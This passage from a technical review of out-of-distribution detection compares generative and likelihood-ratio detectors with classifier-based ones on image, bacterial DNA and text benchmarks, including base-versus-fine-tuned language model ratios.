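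The features and the five candidate classes both come from the label-trained ResNet, so this result does not show that generative modelling succeeds on its own. Temperature scaling, which needs only the ResNet's logits, does slightly better on all three benchmarks.

A generative model can also check a classifier's answer. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (2025) held out CIFAR-10's trucks as the new class and used a diffusion model to estimate the joint likelihood of each image and its predicted label. In the examples shown, a truck that the classifier confidently mislabelled had a much lower joint likelihood than correctly labelled images. This is encouraging because the classifier's confidence alone would have missed that truck, but a few examples are not enough to estimate a detection rate.

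A label can name the source of an image instead of an object in it. *Diffusion-Based Multi-Class Normality for OOD Detection* (2026) uses a class-conditional diffusion model to authenticate printed codes. The model trains only on genuine prints, receives a text prompt naming the printer, and scores each print by reconstruction error.

Even when a generative model uses labels, fitting the data better doesn't make it a better detector. The Mahalanobis detector, for example, is a class-conditional generative model. When Li and colleagues gradually replaced its covariance matrix with the identity matrix, the model fit the in-distribution data worse, but detection steadily improved.

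### Why robust classification is a different task

Generative classifiers have recently done well on a related problem, in which the test data differ from the training data but the classes stay the same. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, compared them with ordinary classifiers on five benchmarks of this kind. They trained every model from scratch. The generative classifiers were diffusion models for images and an autoregressive language model for text. The table gives percentage accuracy on the shifted data or on the group of inputs where the model does worst.

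| Benchmark | Best ordinary classifier | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on unusual backgrounds) | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA (hair colour) | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon (tissue slides from a new hospital) | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW (satellite images) | 31.8 | 35.8 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifiers did better than the standard classifiers on all five datasets, though only barely on CelebA. They were also more accurate on in-distribution data for three of the datasets, but on CivilComments their in-distribution accuracy was only 79.8 per cent, compared with 90.6 per cent for the standard classifier.

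Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute the gains to the training objective. If most waterbirds in the training set appear over water, an ordinary classifier can reach a low loss by recognising water, and training then does little to make it learn the bird's shape. A model of p(x|y) has to model the whole image, so it must learn both the water and the bird.

In these tests, however, the correct label is always one of the known classes. The model has to label a waterbird in a forest as a waterbird, whereas a near-OOD detector has to flag a camel as unfamiliar rather than label it a horse. These goals can conflict, because a detector that flags every unusual background rejects images that a robust classifier would label correctly. A generative classifier also lacks a "none of these" option, since Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the known classes.

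The results still have some relevance to new classes because a generative classifier's training favors keeping features that don't separate its known classes, which an ordinary classifier can discard. These benchmarks measure accuracy, so they don't test whether keeping those features improves the detection of new classes.

### How a reference model cancels shared detail

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed correcting the likelihood without using labels. They assume that an input consists of two independent parts, a background b and a semantic part s that carries the patterns specific to the ID data. The likelihood is then a product:

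p(x) = p(b) · p(s)

A second model, the reference, also factors into p_ref(b) · p_ref(s). Written so that higher means more anomalous, the score is

S(x) = log p_ref(x) − log p(x)

= [log p_ref(b) − log p(b)] + [log p_ref(s) − log p(s)]

If both models describe the background equally well, the first bracket is zero. The remaining term is high when the semantic part is unlikely for ID data but plausible under the reference model.

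The earlier Gaussian example, in which only the coordinate s separates anomalies from ID inputs, shows how much this can help. Suppose the reference model is correct about the other 3,071 coordinates but gives s a variance of 9 instead of 1. All the other terms cancel, which leaves

S(x) = ½ s² (1 − 1/9) − log 3

This ranks inputs by |s|, which raises the AUROC from 0.53 to 0.967. The reference contains no information about where the anomalies are. It only has to be broader in s and equal in every other coordinate, and any variance above 1 in s would give the same ranking.

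The second condition is hard to meet. If the reference model gives the other coordinates a variance of v instead of 1, each one adds ½(1 − 1/v) times its square to the score, and these small errors add up over thousands of coordinates. The AUROC is still about 0.96 at v = 1.01, but it falls to about 0.75 at v = 1.1 and 0.58 at v = 1.5.

A reference can also be too similar to the ID model. If its variance in s is 1.1 instead of 9, the useful term becomes so small that even v = 1.01 lowers the AUROC to about 0.74. Serrà and colleagues raised the practical version of this concern about Ren and colleagues' method, which requires both models to capture the background equally well.

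### New bacteria and new photographs

Ren and colleagues tested the ratio on a realistic near-OOD problem, recognizing new bacteria from short DNA sequences of 250 letters. The ID data came from ten genera (groups of related species) discovered before 2011, and the anomalies came from 60 genera discovered after 2016. A neural network that predicts one letter at a time assigned likelihoods that depended strongly on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence. That share varies widely among bacteria and reveals little about whether a genus is new.

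The reference model is the same kind of network, trained on ID sequences with some letters replaced at random. The replacements destroy longer patterns but preserve rough statistics such as the share of G and C.

| Detector | Labels | AUROC on new genera |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | No | 0.626 |
| Likelihood ratio | No | 0.755 |
| Maximum softmax probability | Yes | 0.634 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Yes | 0.525 |
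| Average of 20 classifiers | Yes | 0.695 |

Here a generative detector trained without labels beats every classifier-based detector in the comparison. The researchers chose the strength of the random changes using other new genera, but they got the same setting with simulated anomalies. Validation AUROC fell from 0.775 at the best setting to 0.551 when the reference model was too similar to the in-distribution model.

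The results varied widely between genera. On *Lelliottia*, one of the closest to the known bacteria, the ratio scored 0.535 and the group of classifiers 0.866. On *Dietzia*, the ratio scored 0.796 and the classifiers 0.306, far worse than guessing. Across all 60 genera, the ratio's AUROC correlated more strongly with genetic distance from the ID data (0.57) than the classifiers' AUROC did (0.28).

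The known classes suggest an explanation that Ren and colleagues did not test. *Lelliottia* is related to the known classes *Escherichia*, *Salmonella* and *Yersinia*, so the classifiers had to learn fine differences within that group. *Dietzia* belongs to the actinobacteria, where the only known class is *Mycobacterium*. A classifier can recognise *Mycobacterium* by features that the whole group shares, and will then confidently classify its relatives as *Mycobacterium*. The four genera on which the classifiers did worst are all actinobacteria. This matches the finding that a network trained on cats but not dogs can mistake dogs for cats.

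On images, the same method mostly improves detection of far anomalies. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Ren and colleagues raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.095 to 0.930. In Heng and colleagues' list, however, a likelihood ratio against a background model scores only 0.520 on CIFAR-100. The background model is trained on CIFAR-10 images with randomly changed pixels, so there is no reason to expect it to assign more probability to camels, a CIFAR-100 class. To help with near anomalies, it probably has to be trained on a wider range of objects.

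### Text: changes of style and new classes

Language models are good test cases for these ideas because they compute exact likelihoods and because broad pretrained versions are easy to obtain. Arora, Huang and He (2021) compared a generative detector with a classifier-based detector of nearly equal size in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on the ID texts and scored new texts by perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token (a word or piece of a word). They also fine-tuned RoBERTa as a classifier on the same data and scored new texts by its maximum softmax probability.

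One test for new classes used the five most common categories of a news collection for training and the other 36 for testing. GPT-2's perplexity scored 0.602 and the classifier 0.789. On encyclopedia entries, with four known classes and ten new ones, the scores were 0.754 and 0.888. The gap found with images therefore also appears in text, even though GPT-2 had been pretrained on a large text collection.

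For changes of domain or style, perplexity beat the classifier in 11 of 12 pairs. With short film reviews as the ID data and business reviews as the anomalies, perplexity scored 0.987 and the classifier 0.575. The classifier's confidence on the business reviews was justified, because it judged whether they were positive or negative with 94.4 per cent accuracy, slightly better than on film reviews.

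Arora and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simulation with two Gaussian classes, where they knew the exact density and the ideal classifier. The density responded to every kind of change, while the classifier responded only to changes in the features that separated the classes. The difference can therefore arise without estimation errors.

### Comparing a language model with its own base

A pretrained language model can also serve as the reference. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, fine-tuned Llama 2 and Mistral models on ID texts and used the score

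S(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_fine-tuned(x)

The base model covers human language in general, which is much broader than the ID data. The two models also start from the same weights, which probably helps them assign similar probabilities to grammar and common words, the shared detail that has to cancel.

The near-OOD tests used requests to digital assistants, with some kinds of request held out as new classes. The table gives the results for Llama 2 7B. The labelled detector measures Mahalanobis distance on a transformer's features.

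| Dataset | Fine-tuned likelihood, no labels | Ratio to base model, no labels | Labelled detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.960 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS | 0.912 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.821 | 0.917 | 0.982 |

The ratio improved on the likelihood in all three tests. It nearly matched the labelled detector on ROSTD and beat it on SNIPS, which shows that a generative detector can find new classes without labels. The labelled detector was clearly better on CLINC150. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that labels help more there because the dataset has 150 known classes, while SNIPS has five after they held out two. A larger Llama 2, with 13 billion parameters, did no better on CLINC150, scoring 0.915.

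The methods compared differ in more than their use of labels. The labelled method dates from 2021 and probably uses a much smaller network. The base models' pretraining data may also have included these public datasets, which would raise p_base for the anomalies and make the ratio look better.

The ratio also corrects a failure like the one with house numbers. When the ID data were long newsgroup posts and the anomalies were short film reviews, the likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.008, because short texts have higher total likelihoods, while the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000. But such far anomalies are easy to detect in text. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) also detected changes in domain almost perfectly, using distances between the features of a pretrained language model without fine-tuning.

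The likelihood ratio can do worse than the plain likelihood when the reference model does not cover the anomalies. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on legitimate text messages and used spam as the anomalies. The plain likelihood scored 0.960 and the ratio only 0.866. Spam often contains deliberate misspellings, which also have low probability under the base model, so dividing by p_base removes some of the evidence. The ratio scored 1.000 after they fine-tuned the reference on spam, but this gave the detector examples of the anomalies.

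The ratio can also fail on very short inputs. The researchers used a version of Llama 2 specialised in mathematics to detect general-knowledge questions. On one set of these, the ratio computed on the question alone had an AUROC of 0.214. When they let the specialised model answer each question and computed the ratio on the answer, the AUROC rose to 0.638. For a model specialised in law, it rose from 0.246 to 0.908 on the same questions. The answers are longer than the questions, and a specialised model often answers an unsuitable question strangely, for example by adding needless calculations.
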